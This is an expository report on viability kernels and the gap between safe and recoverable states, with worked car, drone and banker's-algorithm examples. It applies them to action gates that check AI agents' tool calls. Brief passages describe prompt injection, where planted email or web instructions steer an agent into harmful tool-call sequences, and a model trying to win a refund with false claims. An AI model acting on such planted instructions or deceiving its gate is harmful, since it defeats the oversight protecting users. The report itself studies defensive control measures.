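# Viability kernels and the gap between safe states and recoverable states

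## States, actions and gates

The viability kernel is a concept from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. Given a set of safety rules, the kernel contains every state from which at least one course of action keeps the system within those rules forever. A system can obey the rules now and still be outside the kernel. For example, a car driving at 100 km/h towards a wall three metres away has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. Any safeguard that checks actions one at a time has to account for such states. Developers now put such safeguards between AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out) and the tools those agents use.

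### A car and a parked lorry

Take a car driving down a single lane towards a parked lorry, and look at it once a second. Two numbers describe it: the distance d to the lorry in metres and the speed v in metres per second. Together they make up the *state*, x = (d, v). The *action*, u, is what the driver does with the pedals over the next second, here a change of speed anywhere from −5 (hard braking) to +2. The *transition function* f takes a state and an action and gives the next state:

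x' = f(x, u)

For the car, the new speed is v' = v + u, or zero if that sum is negative, and the new distance is d' = d − v'. These formulas treat the car as moving at its new speed for the whole second, which is crude but keeps the arithmetic short. From 100 metres away at 10 metres per second, holding speed leads to (90, 10) and hard braking leads to (95, 5).

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "hold speed until the lorry is 30 metres away, then brake hard". A starting state and a policy together determine a sequence of states, called a *trajectory*. Under this policy, a car that starts at (100, 10) goes to (90, 10) and so on down to (30, 10), then (25, 5), then (25, 0), where it stays.

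The *safe set* K contains the states that violate no safety rule at the moment the system is in them. If the rules are that the car must not touch the lorry and must not exceed 15 metres per second, then K is the set of all (d, v) with d above 0 and v at most 15. A *safe state* is any state in K. The state (1, 15) is safe by this definition, even though the car is one metre from the lorry and moving at the speed limit.

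The state includes speed, even though the more important rule mentions only distance, because a car 30 metres away could be crawling or about to crash. Frazzoli (2011), in *State-space Models*, defines the state as the information that, together with the inputs from now on, is enough to predict what the system does next. It summarises the past, keeping only what is relevant to the future. If the road might be icy, the state should include grip too. Two situations with the same description should have the same possible futures, at least as far as the safety rules go. If they don't, any check that relies on the description will sometimes give the wrong answer.

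### Rules about the past

Some rules do not look like rules about states. For example, "Do not send mail after reading a secret" forbids only a particular order of the two actions, and a snapshot of the disk and the outbox may not show the order in which they happened.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider works through almost exactly this rule, under the name "No Send after FileRead". He uses a variable that starts at 0 and switches to 1 when the program reads a file. We can add that flag to the state, along with a second flag that switches on if mail goes out while the first is at 1. The current state then records the history the rule depends on, and K is the set of states in which the second flag is still off.

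Rules of this kind are important for AI agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the typical attack, in which an instruction planted in an email or web page steers the agent into a harmful sequence of individually ordinary tool calls. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) enforces similar rules for customer service, such as "look up a flight's details before cancelling it". It expresses them with three operators about the past: what held at the previous relevant event, what happened at least once, and what has held continuously since some event. *Sapien* (2026) uses a different notation for a similar idea, in which a tool call may run only if the calls so far, plus this one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence.

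In principle, there is no limit to how much history a state may have to carry. Schneider's example is a rule that some variable must always equal the sum of its own earlier values, which requires a running total that can grow forever. He thought that real policies would need only modest storage, and a few flags, counters and timestamps are enough for many of them. The more practical worry is whether a flag switches when it should. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them deep in its code. If the flag misses one, the recorded history is wrong.

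A state can include all the right flags and still not show whether the system can remain safe. Suppose an agent has read the secret, which bars it from sending mail, but another rule requires it to mail a report by noon. At eleven o'clock it has broken neither rule, and its state is complete, including the flags and the clock. But it can now keep one rule only by breaking the other. It is in a dead end, a safe state from which the system eventually leaves K whatever anyone does. An observer has all the facts needed to detect this, but must work it out from the transition function.

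### Putting a gate in front of the system

An *action gate* is a component that checks each proposed action before it is executed and admits, blocks or replaces it. In the car, a gate could be an automatic system that overrides the accelerator. LeanGuard, built by Sankar and colleagues, is a gate for language-model agents. When the model proposes an ordinary tool call, such as a refund, host software intercepts it, takes a snapshot of the real customer database, looks up its own record of earlier events and evaluates the policy on those facts. The call runs only if every applicable rule permits it, and missing or malformed data counts as a refusal. The evaluation doesn't use the model's own claims, so the model can't get a refund approved by claiming that the customer has already agreed.

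The monitors that Schneider analysed respond to a forbidden step by terminating the program. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), extended the theory to monitors that can suppress an action or insert others, which is where "blocks or replaces" comes from. As an example of replacement, Sankar and colleagues take an account that has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget: a proposal to spend 70 more could become a proposal to spend 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. (So far they have run their search for replacements only on recorded refusals.)

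A gate is useful because it is often impractical to verify the system itself by proving that its policy never leads out of K. Such a proof can be realistic for a short piece of control software. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that these proofs are often hard even for relatively simple programs, and a large neural network is more complex than those. Testing is the usual substitute, but it provides weak evidence of safety. The same paper points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its precautions within a day. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) explains that an evaluation covers only a finite list of prompts, so a clean result gives very little confidence about the prompts that are not on the list.

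If only actions admitted by the gate reach the world, a proof about the gate and the transition function covers the whole arrangement, even when whatever proposes the actions is opaque. This greatly reduces what has to be checked. The LeanGuard policies for three customer-service domains come to 45 rules in 583 lines of code, which the researchers reviewed by hand, and the same code applies whether the model proposing actions has 0.8 billion or 27 billion parameters. Sankar and colleagues note that their guarantee "concerns the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning".

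The guarantee holds only if every consequential action passes through the gate, the system behind the gate cannot tamper with it, and the gate has accurate information about the current state. Whether anyone can meet these conditions for a general-purpose AI is disputed, but for a narrow system with a fixed list of tools, meeting them is at least an engineering task.

### World model, specification, verifier

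Dalrymple and colleagues stated this approach in its most general form. They use the term *guaranteed safe AI* for any AI system that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, such as the function f in the car example. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A safe set K is about the simplest kind, but specifications can also limit probabilities or whole sequences of events. The *verifier* provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The best evidence is a machine-checkable proof, but a sound upper bound on the probability of failure also counts.

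Without a world model, a verifier can only establish facts about inputs and outputs, for instance that a program never emits a certain command. Harm comes from the effects of a command, so verifying anything about harm requires a model of those effects. The verifier can examine either the AI itself or its individual outputs, and an arrangement that checks individual outputs is a gate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee would hold even if the AI remained uninterpretable.

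The safety guarantee would hold only relative to the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%, and it falls towards zero as the run gets longer, so it can't guarantee safety for ever. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, though an explicit assumption can still be false.

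The specification is much harder to write for some jobs than for others. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal definition, but engineers already write specifications that require robots and drones to stay inside a known region of states. Viability kernels apply to this kind of specification.

The largest public attempt to build all this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only with a checked proof that its behaviour stayed within agreed limits. He later stopped the machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned second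 round of applications to physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now mainly funds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write and check formal proofs. Cybersecurity is the first application, and the programme ends in late 2027.

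ARIA's stated reasons are about speed and politics, and they don't change the logic of gates. Ammann still lists as a possible application a main controller combined with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, certified as one system.

### From one step to all steps

A gate examines one action at a time, while the guarantee people want covers every step there will ever be. Induction connects the two.

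An *invariant* is a property that is true of every state the system can reach. To prove that a property is an invariant, it is enough to show that it is true at the start and that every step preserves it. It is then true after one step, therefore after two, and so on. Abel, Chapman and Demaine (2024), in *State machines*, call this the Invariant Principle, and LibreTexts' *State Machines*, a textbook chapter, credits it to the computer scientist Robert Floyd in 1967. The chapter's example is a robot that starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves only diagonally. Each move changes the sum of its coordinates by 2, 0 or −2, so the sum is always even, which proves without checking any routes that the robot never reaches (1, 0).

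In the car, "the speed is at most 10" is an invariant for a driver who starts at 10 and never accelerates. "The car has not reached the lorry" is not an invariant for a driver who starts 100 metres away and holds 10 metres per second. It is true at the start and for the next nine seconds, but false at the tenth. The nine successful checks did not guarantee the next one, because the property being true at one second does not make it true a second later.

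With a gate in place, only the admitted steps have to preserve the property. If the system starts in K and the gate admits an action only when the next state is also in K (a *next-state check*), then by induction the system never leaves K, provided the gate always has an action it can admit. If it has none, the car keeps moving while the gate rejects one proposal after another, and may leave K. Schneider's monitors avoid this problem by terminating the program, which works as long as a stopped program breaks no rule. Termination fails for one rule he describes, that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

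So the property that the gate checks at each step must be enough to prevent violations at all later steps. It must be true at the start, rule out every violation while it holds, and always leave at least one available action that keeps it true. Membership of K can meet the first two conditions and fail the third.

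## How a run of safe steps ends in a dead end

A smaller version of the car example, simple enough to work through by hand, shows how K fails that third condition. The lane is a row of cells. The car has d free cells ahead of it and a speed of v cells per step. At each step the driver changes v by −1, 0 or +1 (v never drops below 0), and the car then moves forward v cells. The only rule is that the car must not hit the lorry, so K contains every state (d, v) with d at least 0. At d = 0 the car is right behind the lorry but has not hit it.

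### One acceleration too many

The car starts at rest with 15 free cells. The driver accelerates four times and then brakes as hard as the car allows.

| Step | Action | State (d, v) | In K? | Cells needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (15, 0) | yes | 0 |
| 1 | accelerate | (14, 1) | yes | 0 |
| 2 | accelerate | (12, 2) | yes | 1 |
| 3 | accelerate | (9, 3) | yes | 3 |
| 4 | accelerate | (5, 4) | yes | 6 |
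| 5 | brake | (2, 3) | yes | 3 |
| 6 | brake | (0, 2) | yes | 1 |
| 7 | brake | (−1, 1) | no | – |

The last column comes from adding up the cells the car covers while braking. From speed v it moves v − 1 cells in the first step, v − 2 in the second, and so on down to 0, which makes v(v − 1)/2 cells in all. If d is at least that large, the car stops in time, and a stopped car can stay stopped for ever. If d is smaller, no other way of driving helps. Whatever the driver does, the speed after k steps is at least v − k, so within v − 1 steps the car covers at least v(v − 1)/2 cells, which is more than it has. Therefore:

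(d, v) is recoverable exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

The mistake was the fourth acceleration. At (9, 3) the car had nine free cells and needed three to stop. Holding its speed would have taken it to (6, 3), where it could still stop in time. Accelerating took it to (5, 4), where it needed six cells and had five. With one more cell at the start, the same four accelerations would have led to (6, 4), and the car could have stopped with no free cells left between it and the lorry.

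A next-state check admits the fourth acceleration, because (5, 4) is in K. It would even admit a fifth, which leads to (0, 5). In the run above, it first rejects an action at step 7, when the driver is already braking and the two alternatives are worse. A check that looked two steps past the proposed action would also approve the fourth acceleration, because the car can survive two more steps from (5, 4). At speed v, the check may have to look v − 1 steps past the action to find the crash.

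Speeds 0 and 1 have no dead ends, speed 4 has six, and speed 10 has 45. The same pattern appears when time is continuous. In *The region of inevitable collision*, a textbook section on robot motion planning, LaValle (2020) considers a particle of mass 1 that can push itself with a force of at most 1. At speed v, the particle needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance.

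### The banker's algorithm

Programs that share a resource can reach a dead end in much the same way, even though they have no momentum. *Co-operating sequential processes* (Dijkstra, 1968) considers several programs that share a computer's storage. Each program declares the largest number of storage pages it will ever hold at once. It borrows and returns pages one at a time, and it is certain to finish and return them all if it eventually gets the pages it asks for.

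In Dijkstra's example, the computer has 100 pages. One program may need up to 80 and holds 40, and the other may need up to 60 and holds 20. There is no problem yet, because the 40 free pages are enough for either program to get all it may still need. If each program then gets one more page, only 38 are free, and each may need another 39 before it returns any. If both do, each waits for the other forever. Dijkstra called this the "deadly embrace", and it is now usually called *deadlock*.

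His solution treats the computer as a banker who lends out a fixed amount of capital. When a customer asks for another coin, the banker supposes it has been paid and looks for a customer whose largest possible further claim is no more than the cash left. That customer can certainly finish, so the banker counts the whole loan as repaid and repeats the search among the others. If everyone can finish this way, the banker pays the coin. Otherwise, the customer who asked for it must wait.

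Brooklyn College (2019) teaches the algorithm with ten units of a resource and three programs, A, B and C. Suppose three units are free and the loans are these:

| Program | Maximum | Holds | May still ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 5 |

B can finish with the three free units, which brings the free total to five. C can then finish and bring the total to seven, which is enough for A to finish.

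If A asks for one more unit while three are free, granting the request causes no deadlock. But A then holds four and may still ask for five more, with two free. B can finish, which leaves four free, but A and C may each need five, so neither is certain to finish. The only workable order depended on the unit given to A.

Dijkstra (1982) proved in *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm* that if one attempt to find an order fails, no order works, so the banker doesn't have to try them all. A customer who finishes only adds to the banker's cash, so letting B go first can't stop anyone else from finishing. If the search gets stuck, the remaining customers could all ask to borrow up to their limits before repaying anything, and the banker could not lend any of them enough to finish.

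Dijkstra used "safe" for a situation in which the banker can guarantee that everyone finishes, which this report calls "recoverable". Robotics papers often use "safe" for any state that isn't yet a failure. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, note that the safety literature still uses "safe states" in both senses. The claim that a system "stays in safe states" is therefore ambiguous unless the term is defined.

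From (5, 4) the car crashes however well anyone drives, but the bank may still avoid deadlock after lending A the fourth unit, because A might finish without ever asking for its maximum. NYU's *Operating Systems* (2008) notes that many of Dijkstra's unsafe states end well if programs finish early. Williams College's *The banker's algorithm* explains that the method assumes every program will need its limit, and that in an unsafe state the outcome depends on the programs and no longer on the system managing them. The banker can then no longer guarantee that deadlock will be avoided, but it occurs only if the programs make worst-case demands. In control terms, the programs' requests are a *disturbance*, an influence on the next state that neither the agent nor the gate chooses.

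Preparing for the worst case also means the banker will sometimes refuse a loan that would have turned out fine. Still, the method is much less strict than the obvious alternative of admitting programs only while their maximum demands add up to no more than the total available. Here the maximums add up to 20 and there are ten units, so that rule would never let all three programs run together.

The banker is an action gate that, unlike a gate in a car, can always refuse a request. As Dijkstra points out in the 1982 note, postponing a request leaves the pattern of loans unchanged, so if every customer could finish before the request, every customer still can. This works because the customers agree to wait, and the problem would be different if one of them had to be paid by Friday.

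### Inevitable collision states

Robotics has its own name for these states. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined an *inevitable collision state* as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition covers moving obstacles as well as fixed ones. In symbols, with φ standing for a complete sequence of future actions, a state s is an inevitable collision state when

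for every φ there is a time t at which the robot, starting from s and following φ, is in collision.

The time t can depend on φ. Hard braking may delay the crash and swerving may change what the robot hits, but every choice ends in a collision. The inevitable collision states in which the robot has not yet collided are the dead ends for the rule "do not collide". The states that are not inevitable collision states form the viability kernel for that rule.

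LaValle gives an example in which the dead ends cover much more than a strip in front of each wall. A small plane flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. It can't hover or turn around, so it may be unable to avoid a crash. In that case every state inside the cave is a dead end, even in the middle of a wide passage. Every state outside the cave from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in is also a dead end.

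LaValle's definition also excludes the "termination action" that planning theory often includes to end a trajectory. Allowing it would make the problem trivial, because the plane would count as avoiding every crash if its trajectory ended a second before impact. Schneider's monitors terminate programs, which can be a real solution, but terminating the plane's control software would not stop the plane.

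Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, turned the idea into three requirements. A robot deciding how to move should take into account its own dynamics, the future movement of the objects around it, and an unlimited stretch of future time. (The requirements can be relaxed in easy cases. A slow robot can ignore its dynamics, and among fixed obstacles it is enough to look as far ahead as the time needed to stop.)

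He then checked the collision-avoidance methods of several robots that had worked among people. The museum guides Rhino, Minerva and Robox accounted for their own braking but treated walking visitors as if they were standing still. An automated wheelchair called MAid predicted movement by assuming that people keep a constant velocity, but it ignored any collision beyond a fixed time horizon. None of these methods could guarantee that the robot stayed out of inevitable collision states. Yet the robots had run in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems.

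Fraichard conjectured that the robots' record was clean because people were avoiding them, but he ran no experiment to test this. The explanation is plausible. If he is right, we can learn little about the robots from that record, because people may have rescued them from states they could not have escaped by themselves. The same problem arises whenever someone judges a safeguard by its record in a place where others are compensating for its failures unnoticed.

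### Where dead ends come from

The car can reach a dead end because it has momentum: the driver can change its speed only gradually, and it keeps moving in the meantime. The number of dead ends depends on the brakes as much as on the speed. If the driver could reduce v by 2 at each step, the car would go from (5, 4) to (3, 2) and then stop at (3, 0), so (5, 4) would be recoverable. Eisele and colleagues describe a car on a slope with an engine too weak to climb back up. That car hasn't crashed yet, but it will. With a stronger engine, it could recover from the same position.

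Changes outside the system are a second cause. Fraichard considers a robot travelling at speed v along a line while an object comes towards it at speed w. Stopping is not enough, because the object will hit a stationary robot. The robot has to brake and then reverse until it is moving away at speed w. If it can change its speed at a rate of at most a, the distance it needs is

(v + w)²/2a

If the robot is moving at v = 10 metres per second and can brake and reverse at a = 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to avoid hitting a stationary object and 40 metres to avoid one approaching at 10 metres per second. If the object moves faster than the robot can reverse, every position in front of the object is a dead end, no matter how distant. A check with a fixed time horizon would classify the distant positions as safe, because the collision would happen after the horizon.

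Using up a resource can also lead to a dead end. Suppose a drone starts at its base with ten units of charge, uses one unit for every cell it flies, and can land only at the base. Hovering also uses charge. After flying out five cells, it has five units left, exactly enough to return. After the sixth, it has four units and is six cells away. It still has charge, so it hasn't broken the rule against running out in the air, but it will now run out at least two cells short of the base. The state is recoverable only while the charge is at least the distance to the base.

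A deadline works similarly, except that time runs out whether or not anyone acts. If a report takes three hours and is due at noon, an agent that hasn't started by half past nine is in a dead end. It may have taken no action that caused the problem. A gate can therefore push the system into a dead end by rejecting proposals, each for a good reason, until too little time is left.

Finally, a single act can permanently remove an option. Suppose an administrator gives up the only account that can renew a website's security certificate, and nobody can restore the account. If the current certificate is valid for another 30 days, the site will keep passing checks for that long, then violate the rule that it must always have a valid certificate. The agent that owed someone a report by noon also permanently removed an option when it read the secret.

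These causes can combine, and real dead ends will often involve two or three of them. In each case, some feature of the state reduces the possible futures, even though no rule has been broken.

### When every safe state is recoverable

The gap between safe and recoverable states disappears exactly when every safe state has at least one action that leads to another safe state. If every state in K has such an action, the system can stay in K forever, by the same induction as before. Conversely, if every safe state is recoverable, each one must have a first action that keeps the system in K. A set with this property is called *control-invariant*. If K is control-invariant, checking that the next state is safe is enough to avoid dead ends.

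The cell-world car fails the condition at (0, 2), where every action leads to a collision. From (2, 3), braking leads to (0, 2) and any other action hits the lorry at once, so (2, 3) is also a dead end, even though a next-state check would allow braking there. The car can only go from (5, 4) to (2, 3), (1, 4) or (0, 5), which are all dead ends, so (5, 4) is one too.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to be able to stop safely at any time. LaValle notes that for "driftless" systems, which stay where they are when nobody acts on them, the region of inevitable collision contains only the collisions themselves. A robot slow enough to halt on the spot among fixed shelves is nearly driftless. Dijkstra's banker can refuse a loan, which is almost as good because refusing never makes a recoverable situation worse. But refusing can't undo a bad loan, so the banker has to avoid making one.

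Designers can sometimes ensure that every safe state has a safe successor by adding rules. If the cell-world car may never exceed speed 1, the driver can always brake to a standstill without moving another cell, but the car is very slow. A less restrictive rule requires d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 at all times, which allows high speeds when there is room for them. In larger systems, the corresponding inequality is hard to find.

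Stopping is not always safe, though people often assume it is. Fraichard describes automated forklifts and container carriers that brake when their sensors detect an unexpected object. They account for their own braking distance but treat the object as stationary, and he reports that collisions happen. A plane can't stop in mid-air. A program stopped halfway through moving money between two accounts may have taken it from one without paying it into the other.

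When no stop is completely safe, a robot can be designed to meet a weaker guarantee. Workshop abstracts published by Inria, the French computer-science institute, describe a method called PassAvoid that guarantees only *passive motion safety*, which means that if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens. A robot at rest can meet this guarantee indefinitely by staying put, so a moving robot only has to make sure that it can always stop before a collision, although someone may still walk or drive into it once it has stopped.

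### Recoverable, reversible and repairable

In the technical sense, a state is recoverable if the system can start there and stay within the rules forever. The system need not be able to return to where it was, although in everyday speech "recoverable" often means that a situation can be undone or repaired.

In LaValle's example, a car that cannot reverse drives into a dead-end alley. It is stuck, but it can stop and stay there without hitting anything, so its state is recoverable under the rule "do not collide". The state might not be recoverable if another rule required the car to deliver a parcel by noon. The cell-world car also has no reverse gear and can never return to its starting position, yet its first three accelerations were harmless. A gate that admitted only reversible actions would have prevented it from moving at all.

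Suppose an action takes a system from one safe state to another, and a sequence of safe steps takes it back. Both states are recoverable, because the system could repeat the loop forever without breaking a rule. This holds only if the return restores the entire state, including clocks, fuel and flags that record past events. An "undo" button rarely does that. After an agent reads a secret, deleting the copy does not change the fact that the agent has read it, and restoring a file an hour later does not reset the clock.

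Lecture slides from Colorado State University describe a more relaxed alternative to avoiding deadlocks, in which the operating system lets one occur, detects it and then recovers, perhaps by taking resources away from a program. Many computers can reasonably be run this way. But being able to repair a deadlock doesn't make a state recoverable in the sense used here, because the system has already left K when the repair starts, and from a recoverable state it never has to leave K. For his own problem, Dijkstra ruled out any scheme in which the system might have to kill a program halfway through and waste the computing time it had already used. Someone who minds that waste less could drop the rule against deadlock and would no longer need the banker's caution.

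A system in a dead end can't get back to a recoverable state without breaking a rule on the way. If it could get there while staying in K, it could then stay in K for ever, so its starting state would have been recoverable. The same reasoning applies to controllers that are said to "return to safety". In *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025), for example, a robot arm's state counts as viable with respect to self-collision if braking every joint as hard as possible stops the arm before it hits itself. When the arm is outside this set, the controller computes a command to bring it back. If the arm gets back without hitting itself, it was never in a dead end. The set covers only the states in which full braking prevents a self-collision, and the arm may have had another way to avoid one, such as moving one joint aside while slowing the others.

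## The viability kernel

The states from which the robot arm can avoid hitting itself by braking fully form a control-invariant set, because the arm stays in that set as long as it keeps braking fully. Allowing the arm to dodge as well might give a larger control-invariant set. For any system and any safe set K, the viability kernel is the control-invariant subset of K that contains all the others.

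### Definition and existence

For each state x, let Φ(x) be the set of states that the available actions can lead to in one step:

Φ(x) = {f(x, u) : u is an action available in x}

Aubin (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, builds the theory on such sets, so his definitions do not depend on who chooses the action or how. A trajectory is any sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … in which each state after the first belongs to Φ of the state before it. The viability kernel of K is

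Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : at least one trajectory from x₀ stays in K for ever}

In this notation, a set C is control-invariant if, for every x in C, Φ(x) contains at least one state in C.

Any union of control-invariant sets, finite or infinite, is control-invariant. Each state x in the union belongs to one of the sets, say C, so some action leads from x to a state in C, which is also in the union. The union V of all control-invariant subsets of K is therefore itself a control-invariant subset of K, and it is the largest because it contains all the others.

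It remains to show that V equals Viab(K). By induction, at least one trajectory from each state in V stays in V and therefore in K. Conversely, suppose some trajectory from x₀ stays in K forever. The states along it form a control-invariant set, because an action leads from each state to the next. This set is one of those that make up V, so x₀ is in V.

The proof makes no assumptions about f. The states can be positions of a car or the contents of a database.

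The kernel is empty when K's only control-invariant subset is the empty set, which qualifies because it has no state that could fail the test. Aubin calls K a *repeller* in this case. Suppose a drone must not run out of charge in the air, but has nowhere to land and no way to recharge. Every state with charge left is safe, but none is recoverable, however big the battery is. No controller can keep the rules forever, so the designer has to relax a rule, add an action (such as landing at a new site) or settle for a guarantee that ends at a fixed time.

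Surviving for ever is also a stricter requirement than surviving any finite number of steps chosen in advance. Suppose a room has infinitely many doors, and door n opens onto a corridor that is safe for n steps and then ends in failure. Someone in the room can pick a door that keeps them safe for as many steps as they choose, but every door eventually leads to failure, so the room is a dead end. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) gave a numerical example of this effect and proved that a compactness condition rules it out. The condition always holds when there are finitely many states and actions.

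Adding actions never shrinks the kernel, and adding rules never enlarges it. The overlap of the kernels for each rule alone always contains the kernel for the combined rules, but it may also contain dead ends, where the agent can keep any one rule but not all of them. For example, the agent that has read a secret and owes someone a report by noon could obey the ban on mail forever by sending nothing, or meet the deadline by sending the report, but it can't do both. Its state is therefore in both separate kernels but not in the combined one.

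### Some trajectory, every trajectory, and reaching a target

The viability kernel of K contains the states from which *some* trajectory stays in K. The *invariance kernel* of K contains the states from which *every* trajectory stays in K. The *capture basin* of a target contains the states from which some trajectory reaches the target in finite time and stays in K on the way.

A drone delivering a parcel can illustrate all of them. It has five safe states and one failure state, F, in which it runs out of charge in the air.

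| State | Can go to | In viability kernel? | In invariance kernel? | In capture basin of T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: docked for good | A | yes | yes | no |
| B: flying near the base | A, C | yes | no | yes |
| C: too far out to return | D, T | no | no | yes |
| D: lost | F | no | no | no |
| T: delivering the parcel | F | no | no | yes |

At A, the drone is safe whatever anyone does. At B, it can stay safe by landing, but if it flies on to C, it will eventually fall. A gate is unnecessary at A and can't save the drone once it reaches C, so its decision matters only at B.

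In a finite graph like this one, a trajectory that stays in K forever must eventually repeat a state. The kernel therefore consists of the states that can reach a loop without leaving K, and the only loop here is at A. *Viability Kernels and Control Sets* (2000) proves a similar result for a class of continuous systems. In those systems, the kernel is the union of the regions attracted to certain sets, and within each of these sets the system can be steered approximately from any point to any other.

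The capture basin includes C and T, neither of which is recoverable, because a capture basin places no conditions on what happens after the target. Aubin also defines a viability kernel *with target*, which contains the states from which the system can stay in K either forever or until it reaches the target. For the drone, this set is A, B, C and T. This version is often the right one for tasks that finish. For example, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) assume in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that a system stays safe once it enters its goal region. The assumption is reasonable for a docked spacecraft, but here it would hide the fact that the drone falls after the delivery.

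The invariance kernel is the right set when no one trying to keep the system safe controls the action. Aubin uses it for disturbances, and Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn (2012), in *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems*, mention an application to the stability margins of wind turbines. If we assume nothing about how an AI agent without a gate chooses its actions, the agent is guaranteed to obey the rules only when it starts in the invariance kernel.

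### Nagumo's condition

A physical system moves continuously, so it has no next state to check. Instead, each state x has a set F(x) of available velocities, one for each action. "Velocity" here means the rate of change of the whole state, so for a car it includes the change in speed as well as the change in position. A trajectory is a curve x(t) that satisfies

x′(t) ∈ F(x(t))

at almost every time t. Such a condition is a *differential inclusion*. An ordinary differential equation is the special case in which every state has exactly one available velocity. The definition of the kernel stays the same: it contains the states in K from which at least one trajectory remains in K at all times t ≥ 0.

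Control-invariance now has to be a condition on velocities. The condition holds automatically in the interior of K, where the system can move in any direction for a short time without leaving. At each boundary point, at least one available velocity must not point out of K. Control theorists name this condition after Mitio Nagumo, a mathematician at Osaka, and trace it to his 1942 paper on ordinary differential equations, *Über die Lage der Integralkurven gewöhnlicher Differentialgleichungen*.

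To make "not pointing out" precise for sets with corners and other irregularities, viability theory uses the *contingent cone*. At a point x in K, it is

T_K(x) = {v : lim inf (h → 0⁺) dist(x + hv, K) / h = 0}

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of K. Suppose the system leaves x in a straight line at velocity v. If v is in the cone, then for some arbitrarily short times h, the system is either still in K or outside it by a distance that is tiny compared with h. At an interior point, the cone contains every velocity. On a smooth stretch of boundary, it contains those that point inwards or along the boundary, and at a corner it is a wedge. Moving along the tangent to a disc of radius 1 takes the system out of the disc, but only by about h²/2, so tangent velocities are in the cone.

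Aubin and Frankowska (1989), in *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*, state the resulting *viability theorem*. Under some regularity assumptions, every state in K is recoverable if and only if

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in K

and the kernel is the largest closed subset of K that passes the same test with its own cone.

LaValle's particle, which can push itself with a force u between −1 and 1, illustrates the test. If d is its distance from a wall and v is its speed towards the wall, then d′ = −v and v′ = u. Let K be the set of states with d ≥ 0. When the particle touches the wall with v > 0, d is decreasing whatever u is, so every available velocity points out of K. K therefore fails the test, and from some states in K the particle cannot avoid leaving it.

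Now take the smaller set D in which a particle moving towards the wall also has d ≥ v²/2, its stopping distance. The spare distance is m = d − v²/2, and its rate of change is

m′ = −v − vu = −v(1 + u)

At the edge of D, where m = 0, full braking (u = −1) gives m′ = 0, so the particle moves along the edge. Any weaker braking makes m negative. D therefore passes the test, with exactly one usable action at each point of this edge.

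The theorem guarantees that some trajectory stays in the set, but a tangent velocity can still lead out of it. If the particle is at rest against the wall and pushes towards it with full force, its velocity at that instant is tangent to D, but a moment later it has violated the constraint. Aubin points out that discrete time doesn't have this problem, because any action whose next state is in the kernel is harmless.

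### What the theorem assumes

The idea behind the theorem is to move in short steps of length h, each with a velocity from the cone. Each step misses K by an amount that is small compared with h, and the next step starts from a corrected point in K. There are about 1/h corrections per unit of time, so their total size over a fixed period shrinks to zero with h. The paths then approach a trajectory that stays in K. The theorem's assumptions rule out the ways this convergence could fail.

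K has to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. If K is the set of numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, a point moving toward 1 at speed 1 has a velocity in the cone everywhere in K, yet it reaches 1 and leaves. The test does not detect the exit because it covers only points in K, and 1 is not in K.

The set of available velocities must be compact, which in finitely many dimensions means closed and bounded. Suppose the particle can brake with any force less than 1 but not with a force of exactly 1. A particle with any spare distance can stop by braking with a force close enough to 1, but one with no spare distance can't. The recoverable states form a set without its edge, so there is no largest closed set that passes the test.

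The velocities available at each point also have to form a convex set, so that any average of two available velocities is available too. For example, a point on a line might have velocity −1 to the right of zero, +1 to the left, and a choice of either at zero. If K runs from −1 to 1, the velocities at both ends point inwards, so K passes the test. But no trajectory starts at zero. The point can't leave in either direction, because the velocity on each side points back towards zero, and it can't stay there, because 0 is not one of its available velocities. A real machine would jitter around zero, with an average velocity of 0. Convexity makes that average available, so the point can stay at zero.

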